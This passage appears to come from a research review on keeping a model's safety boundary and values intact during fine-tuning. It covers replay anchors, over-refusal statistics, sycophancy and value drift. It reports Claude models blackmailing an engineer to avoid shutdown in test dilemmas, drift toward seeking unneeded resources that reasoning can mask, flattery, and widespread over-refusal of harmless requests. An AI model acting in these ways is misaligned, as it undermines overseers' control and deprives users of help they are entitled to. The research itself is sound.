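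This comparison probably understates what soft targets can do. Zhang and colleagues kept the hard-label loss on outside text in every replay run, and that loss made forgetting worse in the Verilog experiment. They also tried several weights for the feature penalty but only one for the soft targets. With the feature penalty's weight at 1 instead of 100, the score was 55.0%.

### Anchors that the model writes itself

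A developer who adapts someone else's model often has no access to the original safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get a substitute from the model itself, in four steps:

1. Tell the model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as financial crime, and have it repeat the request. They do this for 38 topics.
2. Remove requests that are garbled, repetitive or off topic.
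3. Have the model answer the remaining requests, and use a separate safety classifier to flag unsafe answers, which are usually fewer than one in ten.
4. Rewrite the unsafe answers as safe ones, and mix the resulting examples into the new training data, where they make up 10% of the total.

They tested this on four models and five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for two of the models, averaged over the tasks.

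| Safety examples in the mix | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Model's own requests and answers, unfiltered | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| After filtering the requests | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| After also removing unsafe answers | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| After rewriting unsafe answers instead | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Aegis, a public safety dataset | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| BeaverTails, another public dataset | 31.60 | 14.01 |
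| The model's original safety data | not public | 0.60 |

OLMo 2 was already very safe, and its own answers worked about as well as its original safety data. Llama 3's own answers barely helped until Fang and colleagues rewrote the unsafe ones. Using supplied answers from BeaverTails made both models far more harmful than fine-tuning without any safety examples did, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy, unverified data.

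The rewriting step also changes behavior, because it trains the model to refuse some requests it used to carry out. One of these asked for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. Llama originally helped, which many people would consider entirely appropriate. Fang and colleagues measured harmful responses and performance on the new tasks but not over-refusal, so the 0.58% may have come with an increase in over-refusal like the one Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found.

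More safety data did not always help. When Llama was fine-tuned on school mathematics, raising the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% increased the rate of harmful responses on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%.

### Why the target changes which examples look best

Fang and colleagues call the requests that drew unsafe answers "difficult" cases at the safety boundary. Including these cases with Llama's own answers made the model slightly less safe than leaving them out (5.99% compared with 4.99%), but including them with rewritten answers made it much safer.

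This evidence is only suggestive, because one unsafe answer doesn't show that a request is borderline. Llama may have complied with some of these requests every time, which would make those clear-cut mistakes. The number of difficult cases could also have contributed. Fang and colleagues draw difficult and easy cases equally when they have enough of both, whereas a random sample would contain at most slightly more than a tenth as many difficult cases as easy ones.

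The earlier logistic regression example, with its constant downward push of 0.3, shows the interaction more cleanly once we add supplied refusals. With a single anchor resisting the push, the logits would settle at these distances from their original values:

| Anchor | Supplied refusal | Soft target |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | up by 0.65 | down by 1.30 |
| Clear-cut | down by 3.75 | down by 3.80 |

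Researchers who tested only clear-cut anchors would find that the target makes almost no difference. If they instead used only supplied refusals as targets, they would find that borderline anchors make the model refuse more than before, and they might attribute this to the choice of requests when the labels caused it.

The supplied refusal leaves the borderline logit closer to its original value than the soft target does, but only because the refusal raises the logit while the push happens to lower it. If the push faded as the model learned the mortgage data, the soft target would return the logit to its original value, while the supplied refusal would keep raising it.

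The same problem affects the evidence from image classifiers. Most of the experiments in which borderline images did worse than random ones used hard class labels as targets. Pan and colleagues instead held the network's own probabilities steady and found that high-curvature images did better than random ones. The studies differ in many other ways, including how much the networks forgot, but the choice of target could partly explain their disagreement.

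Even with soft targets, the hardest examples aren't always the best choice. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) examined which examples to keep when a student model learns from a teacher's output probabilities. Hard examples worked best with plenty of data, but examples of medium difficulty worked better as the amount of data shrank. The student was still learning the task, so the result may not hold for a model that already has the behavior.

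The choice of target matters most to the bank on borderline requests. If it wants to keep the original behavior there, soft targets computed on the model's own answers are the safest option on this evidence. On clear-cut requests, the model's own stored answers would probably work almost as well, and the engineers wouldn't need to store or recompute the original probabilities. If the bank thinks the original model handles some requests wrongly, it has to supply better answers and check what else they change. It could correct the model first, test it for over-refusal, and then use the corrected model's probabilities as the soft targets during mortgage training.

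## Which examples preserve the line between refusing and helping

After deciding what the anchors should teach, the bank's designers still have to choose the requests, including some that the model should answer. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of refusals in language models, but in most of them the model learns a new boundary. Their results therefore apply only by inference to a bank meant to preserve an existing one.

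### Typical requests and balanced categories

Pham and colleagues tested a situation similar to the bank's. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples chosen from a pool of 2,483. They either picked equal numbers at random from each category of harm ("balanced" in the table) or picked the examples closest to each category's center ("central"). They also tried both methods using only examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request. The table gives the average harm score on 700 harmful requests, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe).

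| Selection | 50 examples | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Central | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Central, refusals only | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With 100 examples, the central set did clearly better than the balanced one (1.52 compared with 1.82). With 1,000, it did slightly worse (0.60 compared with 0.53), and random selection was close to both at 0.57. The order also reversed on a second safety test, SALAD-Bench, where harmful compliance was 28.6% for the central set and 37.1% for the balanced one with 100 examples, and 8.7% and 6.4% with 1,000.

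The central rule always picks the same examples, so each of its scores comes from a single run and has no estimate of chance variation. The balanced score at 100 examples has an interval of ±0.20, so the gap of 0.30 could shrink considerably if someone repeated the experiment. However, the pattern agrees with Hacohen and Tuytelaars's results for herding, which beat random selection with a 4% buffer but not with a 40% one. The 100 and 1,000 safety examples here are also about 4% and 40% of the pool.

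Part of the central set's advantage may come from its examples being mostly refusals, rather than from their being typical. Keeping only refusals improved the balanced score at 100 examples from 1.82 to 1.59, but the central score only from 1.52 to 1.48. The remaining gap of 0.11 between the two selection rules is within the margin of error. The pool also contained answers that a developer wouldn't want to copy. For example, one response to a harmless request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies warned that robbery is illegal, which Pham and colleagues count as a needless refusal.

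None of their rules used the model's own refusal rate, and they didn't test a set of borderline examples. The results compare typical requests with varied ones, so we can't use them to compare clear-cut requests with borderline ones.

It is also unclear how much behavior the main model had to lose. The paper names the plain version of Llama 2 7B, not the safety-trained chat version that Meta also released. Models that had already learned to follow instructions safely provide clearer tests of preservation. With 100 safety examples, Llama 3 Instruct had a harm score of 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random examples. For Qwen 2.5 Instruct, the scores were 0.97 and 1.09. These tests support spreading anchors across categories, but they didn't include the central rule.

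Pham and colleagues also found that the model refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest as they added safety examples. If a bank used 1,000 refusals instead of 100, its model might therefore refuse some fraud-prevention questions it would otherwise answer.

### Why refusals alone push the boundary outward

Training on refusals affects harmless requests because they share most of their features with harmful ones. We can see this by giving the logistic regression model three features. Every request has the constant feature, requests about fraud also have a topic feature, and requests to commit fraud have a third feature for harmful intent. Suppose the logit for refusal is

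s = −6 + 4·(topic) + 4·(harmful intent).

If the engineers train this model on a harmful request labeled "refuse", the gradient is the same for all three weights, so they rise by the same amount. The table shows the result after each weight has risen by 1.

| Request | Refusal probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | 88% | 99% |
| Explain how to spot a phishing email | 12% | 50% |
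| Explain a fixed-rate mortgage | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The training was meant to raise the first probability by 11 points, but it raised the second by 38. The model could not have learned from the data that intent was the feature that mattered.

Adding the harmless phishing question, labeled "answer", fixes most of this. At the start, it and the harmful request pull with equal strength, 0.12, in opposite directions. Their pulls on the constant and the topic weight cancel, so only the weight on harmful intent grows. The mortgage question would help little, because its pull is only 0.002 and it doesn't involve the topic weight.

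Language models behave similarly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmful requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these edited requests before safety training and 100% after training on the harmful originals alone. Adding harmless instructions to the training lowered the rate only to 71%.

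The choice of harmless examples greatly affected how often the trained model refused ordinary requests. With general instructions from Alpaca as the harmless half, it refused 57% of the ordinary user requests in a test set called Koala and 96% of school mathematics problems. With cleaned-up requests instead, it refused 21% of the Koala requests and 1% of the mathematics problems, but harmful compliance on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

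The researchers then rewrote the cleaned-up requests to resemble the harmful ones less. Refusals on Koala rose to 55% with a mild rewrite and to 60% with a looser one, while harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless examples thus prevented over-refusal better when they closely resembled the harmful requests. Yet the original model had answered about 96% of them, so they weren't borderline for it. They were useful because the refusal training would otherwise have led the model to refuse requests like them. The bank could therefore include a fraud-prevention question that its model always answers, if the refusals among its anchors might lead the model to start refusing it.

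### Adding harmless examples near the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse political persuasion but still answer factual political questions, and they used pairs of requests to measure both. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Before training, the model refused only 9.5% of persuasion requests, so this study taught it a new boundary.

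One version of the model was trained on about 32,000 refusals, and another on the same refusals plus 4,986 harmless requests, each the harmless half of a pair. Both versions were tested on 1,539 pairs from a separate source.

| Training data | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 32.9% | 91.9% |
| Refusals and harmless boundary examples | 4.2% | 87.7% |

For every 1,000 pairs, the added examples led the model to answer 288 more harmless requests and 42 more harmful ones. This is a net benefit unless a developer considers a harmful answer at least about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That judgment may be easy to make for persuasion but not for instructions on committing fraud.

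Repeating three of the training recipes with a second random seed changed the figure for harmless requests by at most 6.5 points and the figure for harmful requests by at most 3.1. The large reduction in over-refusal is well beyond that variation, but the 4.2-point loss on harmful requests is only slightly beyond it.

The benefit was also limited to the boundary that the added examples covered. In another comparison, Qwen had already trained on general harmless questions as well as refusals. It refused 13% of the harmless requests in XSTest but 53% of the harmless halves of the political pairs. Adding boundary examples reduced refusals of the harmless halves to 4.6% and left the XSTest rate unchanged. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, with refusals of the harmless halves falling from 82% to 29%. Someone who tests a bank of examples only on XSTest could easily miss over-refusal at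 the bank's own boundary.

These examples were designed to be borderline, but nobody selected them by how often Qwen refused. The generation targets were clear contrasts in 40% of pairs, borderline ones in 40% and a mixture in the rest. The result supports using matched pairs, but it can't show whether the pairs should be ones the model is uncertain about.

### Broad coverage of harm and hard harmless requests

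The refusals also need to cover many kinds of harm. With this in mind, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful and half harmless, in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*.

To choose the harmful half, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, some of which match recognizable ideas such as biological weapons. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety prompts than in general ones. They then added prompts one at a time, each time taking the prompt x with the largest value of

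(number of safety features that x newly covers) / (number of words in x).

Without the division by length, the rule favored long jailbreak prompts, and the trained model did worse on simple harmful questions.

To produce the harmless half, one language model rewrote mild requests until a safety classifier flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless. One example is a request for how to clean up spilled alcohol in a bar quickly without anyone noticing. The stored answers help with the harmless part and warn about any risk. A professional annotator checked 200 of these prompts and found that 91% met the standard.

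Li and colleagues compared their set with random sets of the same size from existing safety collections, using two models without safety training. The table shows percentages averaged over six measures of harmful responses and five of over-refusal.

| 2,400 training examples | Llama 3.1: harmful | Llama 3.1: over-refusal | Qwen 3.5: harmful | Qwen 3.5: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad harmful and hard harmless | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
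| Random from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| Random from TRIDENT-Core | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| Random from WildJailbreak | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |

The new set gave much lower over-refusal, though it did not produce the fewest harmful responses. It also did better on Llama than the full WildJailbreak set of 262,000 examples, which gave 10.8% harmful responses and 28.5% over-refusal. The TRIDENT collections contain no harmless requests, so comparisons with them test the mixture and the selection method together.

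An ablation on Llama tested the effect of mixing harmful and harmless requests, with 2,400 examples in every condition. Training on harmful requests alone gave 2.1% harmful responses and 56.5% over-refusal. Training on harmless requests alone gave 27.4% harmful responses and 18.1% over-refusal. Compared with harmful requests alone, using half of each halved over-refusal but raised harmful responses by 2.3 points. Li and colleagues also combine the two rates in an F1 score, which was 82.3 for the mixture, 60.3 for harmful requests alone and 77.0 for harmless requests alone. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, so these scores don't show that harmless anchors alone would be better for a bank than harmful ones alone.

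They tested coverage separately by choosing 1,200 harmful prompts from a single collection in several ways. Averaged over the six measures, the rate of harmful responses was 13.1% with random prompts, 12.2% with a representative prompt from each cluster of similar ones, and 8.9% with the coverage rule. At this size, typical examples again did little better than random ones, but covering more kinds of harm clearly helped. However, a set chosen to cover as few safety features as possible gave 13.2%, hardly worse than random, so the number of features covered can't fully explain the results. This comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

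### Harmful requests that the model gets wrong

No published study appears to have directly compared clear-cut and borderline safety anchors by measuring the original model's refusal rates and then testing what each kind preserves during later fine-tuning. Two experiments come fairly close.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a set of harmful requests and called a request easy if the model refused it and hard if the model gave an unsafe response. It then mixed either easy or hard requests into later fine-tuning, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. Hard requests led to lower harmful compliance than easy ones in all three models.

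This is evidence against using only easy refusals, but not quite evidence for borderline anchors. The original model had answered the hard requests, so training on refusals corrected old mistakes as well as protecting old refusals. As with Fang and colleagues' difficult cases, some of these requests may have been clear-cut cases that the model got wrong. The comparison also covers only harmful compliance, and the logistic regression example suggests that refusals that influence the model this strongly would also raise over-refusal.

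Zhang and colleagues then developed a finer score, which measures how much more a stored answer resembles a refusal, in the model's internal activations, than the model's own answer does. When they added safety examples amounting to 1% of the data, Llama 3 8B's harmful-compliance rate, averaged over seven tasks, was 13.7% with this score and 59.2% with random selection. The examples came from BeaverTails, the public dataset that made models more harmful in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Selecting for clear refusals would leave out many of the dataset's bad answers, so the improvement may come as much from better labels as from harder requests.

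Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured difficulty more carefully. They sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak-style prompts. They set aside the 2,607 clear-cut prompts to which the model never responded harmfully. Of the 2,388 prompts with mixed results, they trained on either the half that drew harmful responses most often or a random half, using the model's own safe responses as hard labels. They also tried adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and repeated everything with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives rates on WildJailbreak's test prompts, in percent.

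| Training data | 8B: harmful compliance | 8B: over-refusal | 3B: harmful compliance | 3B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

When the examples included only harmful prompts, both models refused most harmless prompts, and it hardly mattered which half was used. When harmless prompts were included too, the hardest half further reduced compliance with harmful prompts, while the random half caused less over-refusal.

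Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half teaches finer distinctions because it includes easier prompts. A simpler explanation is that the hardest half pushes the model more strongly toward refusing. In logistic regression, the push from a safe response used as a hard label equals the share of responses that were harmful. From the distribution they report for the 8B model, that share averages roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the whole pool, so the hardest half starts with nearly twice the push. Giving the hardest half about half the weight would test this explanation. If over-refusal then matched that of the random half, the two sets of prompts would differ mainly in how strongly they push the model toward refusing.

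Even in the hardest half, only about one in six prompts was borderline, drawing harmful responses between 40% and 60% of the time. Most drew them less often. Because the experiment aimed to make the models safer, it also can't show which prompts would have best preserved the original boundary. Soft targets would remove the initial push from both halves.

The way developers collect refusals can also unintentionally exclude difficult requests. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed Qwen to refuse each harmful prompt and kept only the successful refusals. The first attempt failed for 8,009 prompts, or 19.9% of the pool, which they suggest may be the hardest cases. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. They don't claim that recovering these prompts improved the final model, but discarding them would have left part of the intended boundary without examples.

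The bank could make the same mistake by sampling one response to each request and keeping only the requests its model refuses. This would remove 40% of the requests that the model refuses 60% of the time, but only 1% of those it refuses 99% of the time. The filtered set would look consistent but contain too few borderline cases. The engineers should keep the borderline requests, and use soft targets if they want to preserve the original refusal rates.

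### Why the two sides need different anchors

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks usually makes a model more willing to answer, as it did for Mistral and Llama in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests. Harmful-side anchors directly counter that change. Harmless-side anchors are needed largely because hard-labeled refusals can make the model refuse too much. Soft-target refusals don't have this effect, so a bank that uses them might need fewer harmless anchors. Using none would be risky, because fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own answers to ordinary prompts, its refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 22% to 32%.

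The evidence also suggests choosing harmful and harmless examples differently. Covering many kinds of harm gave fairly consistent gains for the harmful requests, while similarity to the harmful requests mattered most for the harmless ones. The bank could therefore choose the fraud requests first, with a quota for each topic, and then find or write a similar harmless request for each, filling its 100 places with 50 pairs.

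An even split between harmful and harmless examples is a reasonable starting point, though not a proven optimum. It reduced over-refusal in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer compared with a 70:30 split. In Li and colleagues' validation tests, 1,200 harmful examples alone gave 12.0% over-refusal and 0.85% harmful responses. Adding 600 harmless examples changed these rates to 4.0% and 1.45%, and adding another 600 changed them to 1.4% and 1.10%. The first 600 produced most of the reduction in over-refusal, so a bank more worried about fraud than about unhelpfulness could use fewer harmless anchors than harmful ones. If filtering the mortgage data by gradient size, the method Bach and colleagues used, reduced the drift toward answering, the bank might need fewer of both.

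Harmless anchors take more work to write than harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues could attach a general refusal to almost any harmful request that lacked one, but each harmless question needs a specific answer. The original model can supply most of these answers, unless it wrongly refuses the question.

That condition matters because even capable models can be much better on one side of the boundary than on the other. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents matched tasks that varied how risky an action looked separately from whether the agent had permission to take it. GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. In 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common way to fail a matched pair was to fail only the authorized task.

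The bank's model may have a similar weakness, so the engineers should check how it responds to each harmless request before using that request as an anchor.

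## Values that are not refusals

The bank also wants to keep good behavior unrelated to fraud. Its model should be honest with customers, stay even-handed on political questions and put a customer's interests ahead of a sale. Mortgage training could weaken these values too, but a boundary between refusing and answering doesn't describe them well.

One reason is that honesty comes in degrees. A model asked about a bad letter can praise it, mention the faults in passing or list them all. The engineers could score each response from −2 (flattering) through 0 (accurate) to +2 (needlessly harsh), but the average would be misleading because a model that flatters half its customers and insults the other half would average 0. The bank needs to track the share of responses that are too flattering separately from the share that are too harsh, as it does with harmful compliance and over-refusal.

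A model can also err in two directions on other values. A sycophantic model, one that tells people what they want to hear, will abandon a correct figure as soon as a customer disputes it, but a model that never gives way will reject valid corrections. A model can fail to be even-handed by taking sides, or take even-handedness too far by treating a settled fact as a matter of opinion. A model with too little concern for a customer's interests might recommend an expensive loan, and one with too much might lecture her about her spending.

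The hard cases also differ. A request may be hard to classify as fraud because the customer's intent is unknown, while a case involving values may be hard even when all the facts are known, because the considerations still have to be weighed. If a customer's poem is weak and she would be hurt to hear it, the honest answer and the kind answer are both clear, but they conflict.

### Honest feedback on a customer's writing

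Suppose customers sometimes ask the bank's model to comment on something they have written.

In a clear-cut anchor, a customer might ask whether his letter disputing a charge is ready to send. The letter is polite and well organized, but the amount is $45 in the first line and $54 in the last. The stored reply is "This is clear and polite. The amount is $45 at the start and $54 at the end, so correct that before you send it." Hardly anyone would object to this reply. It guards against flattery, such as calling the letter perfect, and against harshness, such as calling it careless or rewriting every sentence because of one wrong figure.

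In one possible borderline anchor, a customer asks whether the eulogy she will read at her father's funeral tomorrow is good. It is moving, but it tells the same story about his garden twice. The original model mentions the repetition in 11 of 20 attempts and offers only praise in the other 9. In one reply it says, "The story about the garden brings him to life. It comes up twice, so if you'd like a shorter speech, you could leave out the second telling." A flattering model would call the eulogy flawless even though she still has time to make an easy cut, while a harsh one would list every weakness the night before the funeral. The case is borderline both because the model's behavior varies and because thoughtful people would disagree about whether to mention the repetition.

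In one boundary pair, two customers apply for the same job as a branch manager. Each asks whether their letter shows an ability to lead a team, and adds that the job has been a dream for years. The letters differ only in one sentence, which is "I led a team of six and cut complaints by a third" in the stronger letter and "I am a people person who always gives 110%" in the weaker one. The stored reply to the stronger letter is yes and mentions the drop in complaints. The reply to the weaker one is "not yet" and suggests adding an example. A flattering model would wrongly say yes to the weaker letter, and a harsh one would wrongly say no to the stronger letter.

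In some useful pairs, the model should give both examples the same assessment. If the customer says that a friend wrote the letter, the assessment should stay the same because the letter's merits haven't changed. To test even-handedness, the engineers could swap the names of two political parties in a question and check that the model applies the same standard.

We can extend the logistic regression example to show what a conflict between values adds. Let T be how much the customer needs to know about a weakness and K how much hearing about it would hurt. Suppose the logit for mentioning the weakness is

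s = aT − bK,

where a is the weight on truth and b the weight on kindness, both 1 in the original model. Mortgage data full of warm, reassuring replies might raise b. The table shows how three anchors with soft targets would respond. As before, the pull is the gap between the original probability and the current one.

| Anchor | T | K | Mentions weakness at b = 1 | At b = 1.5 | Pull | At b = 3 | Pull |
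|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with the wrong amount | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Weaker job letter | 7 | 3 | 98% | 92% | 0.06 | 12% | 0.86 |
| Eulogy | 3.2 | 3 | 55% | 21% | 0.34 | 0.3% | 0.55 |

The letter with the wrong amount never resists the change, however large, because pointing out the error hurts nobody. The weaker job letter is equally clear-cut, but kindness counts against an honest answer, so this anchor strongly resists a collapse. The eulogy resists a small shift best, and it is the only one of the three that offers much resistance to a shift toward harshness. If b fell to 0.5, the model would mention the repetition 85% of the time instead of 55%, while the two clear-cut probabilities, already at 98%, could hardly rise.

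A clear-cut example of a value can include a conflict or lack one, and whether it does may matter more than the example's distance from the boundary. The toy model covers only whether a reply mentions a weakness, not the reply's tone, which depends on the stored text.

### How fine-tuning changes values

Fine-tuning can change the opinions a model expresses even when nobody intends it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training. They sampled five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined drift as the change in the average probability of a stance.

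They started with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that had learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers that the bank plans, changed their stances quickly. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models were picking up the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although both collections are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions.

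Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, which compares two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. They describe the further drift with two standard datasets as minimal, though some shifts were sizeable. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 0.20 with one algorithm, PPO, and by 0.27 with another, SimPO. The effect was usually much smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. They attribute this to the data, since the two answers in most standard pairs take similar stances and differ mainly in style.

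To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was preferred, a third algorithm, DPO, raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes departures from the starting model's probabilities, and the stances drifted more when the researchers weakened that penalty.

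The supervised stage of this study tests how models acquire values. The preference stage also tests preservation to a limited extent, since the models already had stances that later training could change, but it included no anchors. Its results suggest that new data pose the greatest risk to a value when the good and bad answers being contrasted differ on that value.

Mortgage answers have a tone, even though they rarely take a stance on immigration. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm replies raised sycophancy by 11 percentage points and lowered factual accuracy. A bank that trains its model on friendly customer-service exchanges might therefore get a model that praises the weaker job letter.

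Other evidence points to supervised fine-tuning as the stage to monitor. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models during training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained two Gemini models using only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. These models closely resembled the released versions on ethical dilemmas, over-refusal and several other tests. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other model families.

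Removing visibly flattering answers from the mortgage data may not be enough. Google DeepMind's team found in a follow-up that filtering unwanted behavior out of supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a teacher model's sycophancy can pass to another model through preference data on neutral subjects. If the bank used another model to write its mortgage answers, its own model might learn the other model's flattery.

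Fine-tuning on specialist subjects can shift values as well. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, fine-tuned three models of different sizes on material such as mathematics, medicine and law, and report that the models' scores on four broad dimensions of cultural values shifted sharply. Their remedy is to leave the main model unchanged, rather than use replay, and train a separate model to rewrite its answers toward a chosen profile of ten values, such as security and benevolence. Training rewards the rewriter for matching the profile and keeping the original facts.

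The rewriter scored 0.87 for factual consistency, against 0.84 for the best commercial model that Chen and colleagues prompted to do the same job. Its similarity to the target profile was 0.71, up from 0.67 before training. Gemini 3 Pro came slightly closer to the target, at 0.75 to 0.76, but its consistency fell as low as 0.49 when given detailed instructions. These results measure how well a second model can adjust values, but they don't show whether the first model's values survive training. The bank would still have to teach its model about mortgages and would then rely on the rewriter to repair any drift.

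### How the training objective affects persona drift

The bank could also limit drift through the training objective. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same harmless data and measured persona drift with questions that test for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic attitudes. One objective was KL regularization, which adds a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. (The paper's formula subtracts this penalty, which would reward departures, but the description makes clear that this is a misprint.)

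When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, most changes were within the margin of error at small and medium training sizes. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO both clearly increased agreement with these attitudes. There was no significant drift at any size with KL regularization or with ORPO, an objective that combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison between safe and unsafe answers. The bank's training run could easily be large enough for these differences to appear, since 4,000 exchanges of 200 tokens each come to 800,000 tokens.

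This tests preservation, because the models already had settled personas. Vennemeyer and colleagues used no stored examples, but their KL penalty uses the same kind of target as a soft-target anchor. They applied the penalty to the new task's own prompts, an approach that barely helped preserve instruction following in *InstructReplay*. The persona drift was modest to begin with, so a weak constraint may have been enough.

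Stability on these questions doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. Scores for truthfulness, gender bias and toxicity changed little under most objectives, including those that produced persona drift. Harmful compliance with jailbreak prompts averaged 11.5% with KL regularization and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning across all training sizes on the mathematics data. A bank that measured only attitudes or only refusals could miss a change in the other.

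### Drift that reasoning can hide

A model can appear to keep a value in one setting and lose it in another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5 9B, which can reason before it answers. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measures whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Kaplan kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, so their labels are agreed, but they still offer the model a temptation, like the weaker job letter.

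Kaplan fine-tuned the model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful to produce drift of known strength. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of aligned answers compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
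| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With 75% harmful answers, the model looked unchanged when it reasoned first, but its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower when it didn't. Measurements of its internal activations also changed steadily with the harmful share. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much of the drift as real reasoning did, though that estimate is less certain. If the bank turned reasoning off to save money, customers could encounter behavior that the bank had never tested.

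Kaplan also measured the test's precision by sampling each unchanged model twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points. With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points when the original model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. With reasoning off, that rate was about 85% and the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 8 points, so the 4.7-point drop in the table is uncertain. Clear-cut cases make more precise tests because the model's answers to them vary less.

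With reasoning on, training on correct medical advice alone barely changed the rate of aligned answers, which went from 95.6% to 96.6%. This is evidence that harmless fine-tuning may leave some clear-cut values intact without anchors. A single overall score can also hide changes in individual behaviors. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not move although two of them clearly shifted. The bank should therefore measure honesty and even-handedness separately.

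### Teaching values through hard cases and reasons

AI companies have begun to teach values through difficult situations and written principles. Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. The average rate of harmful actions across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

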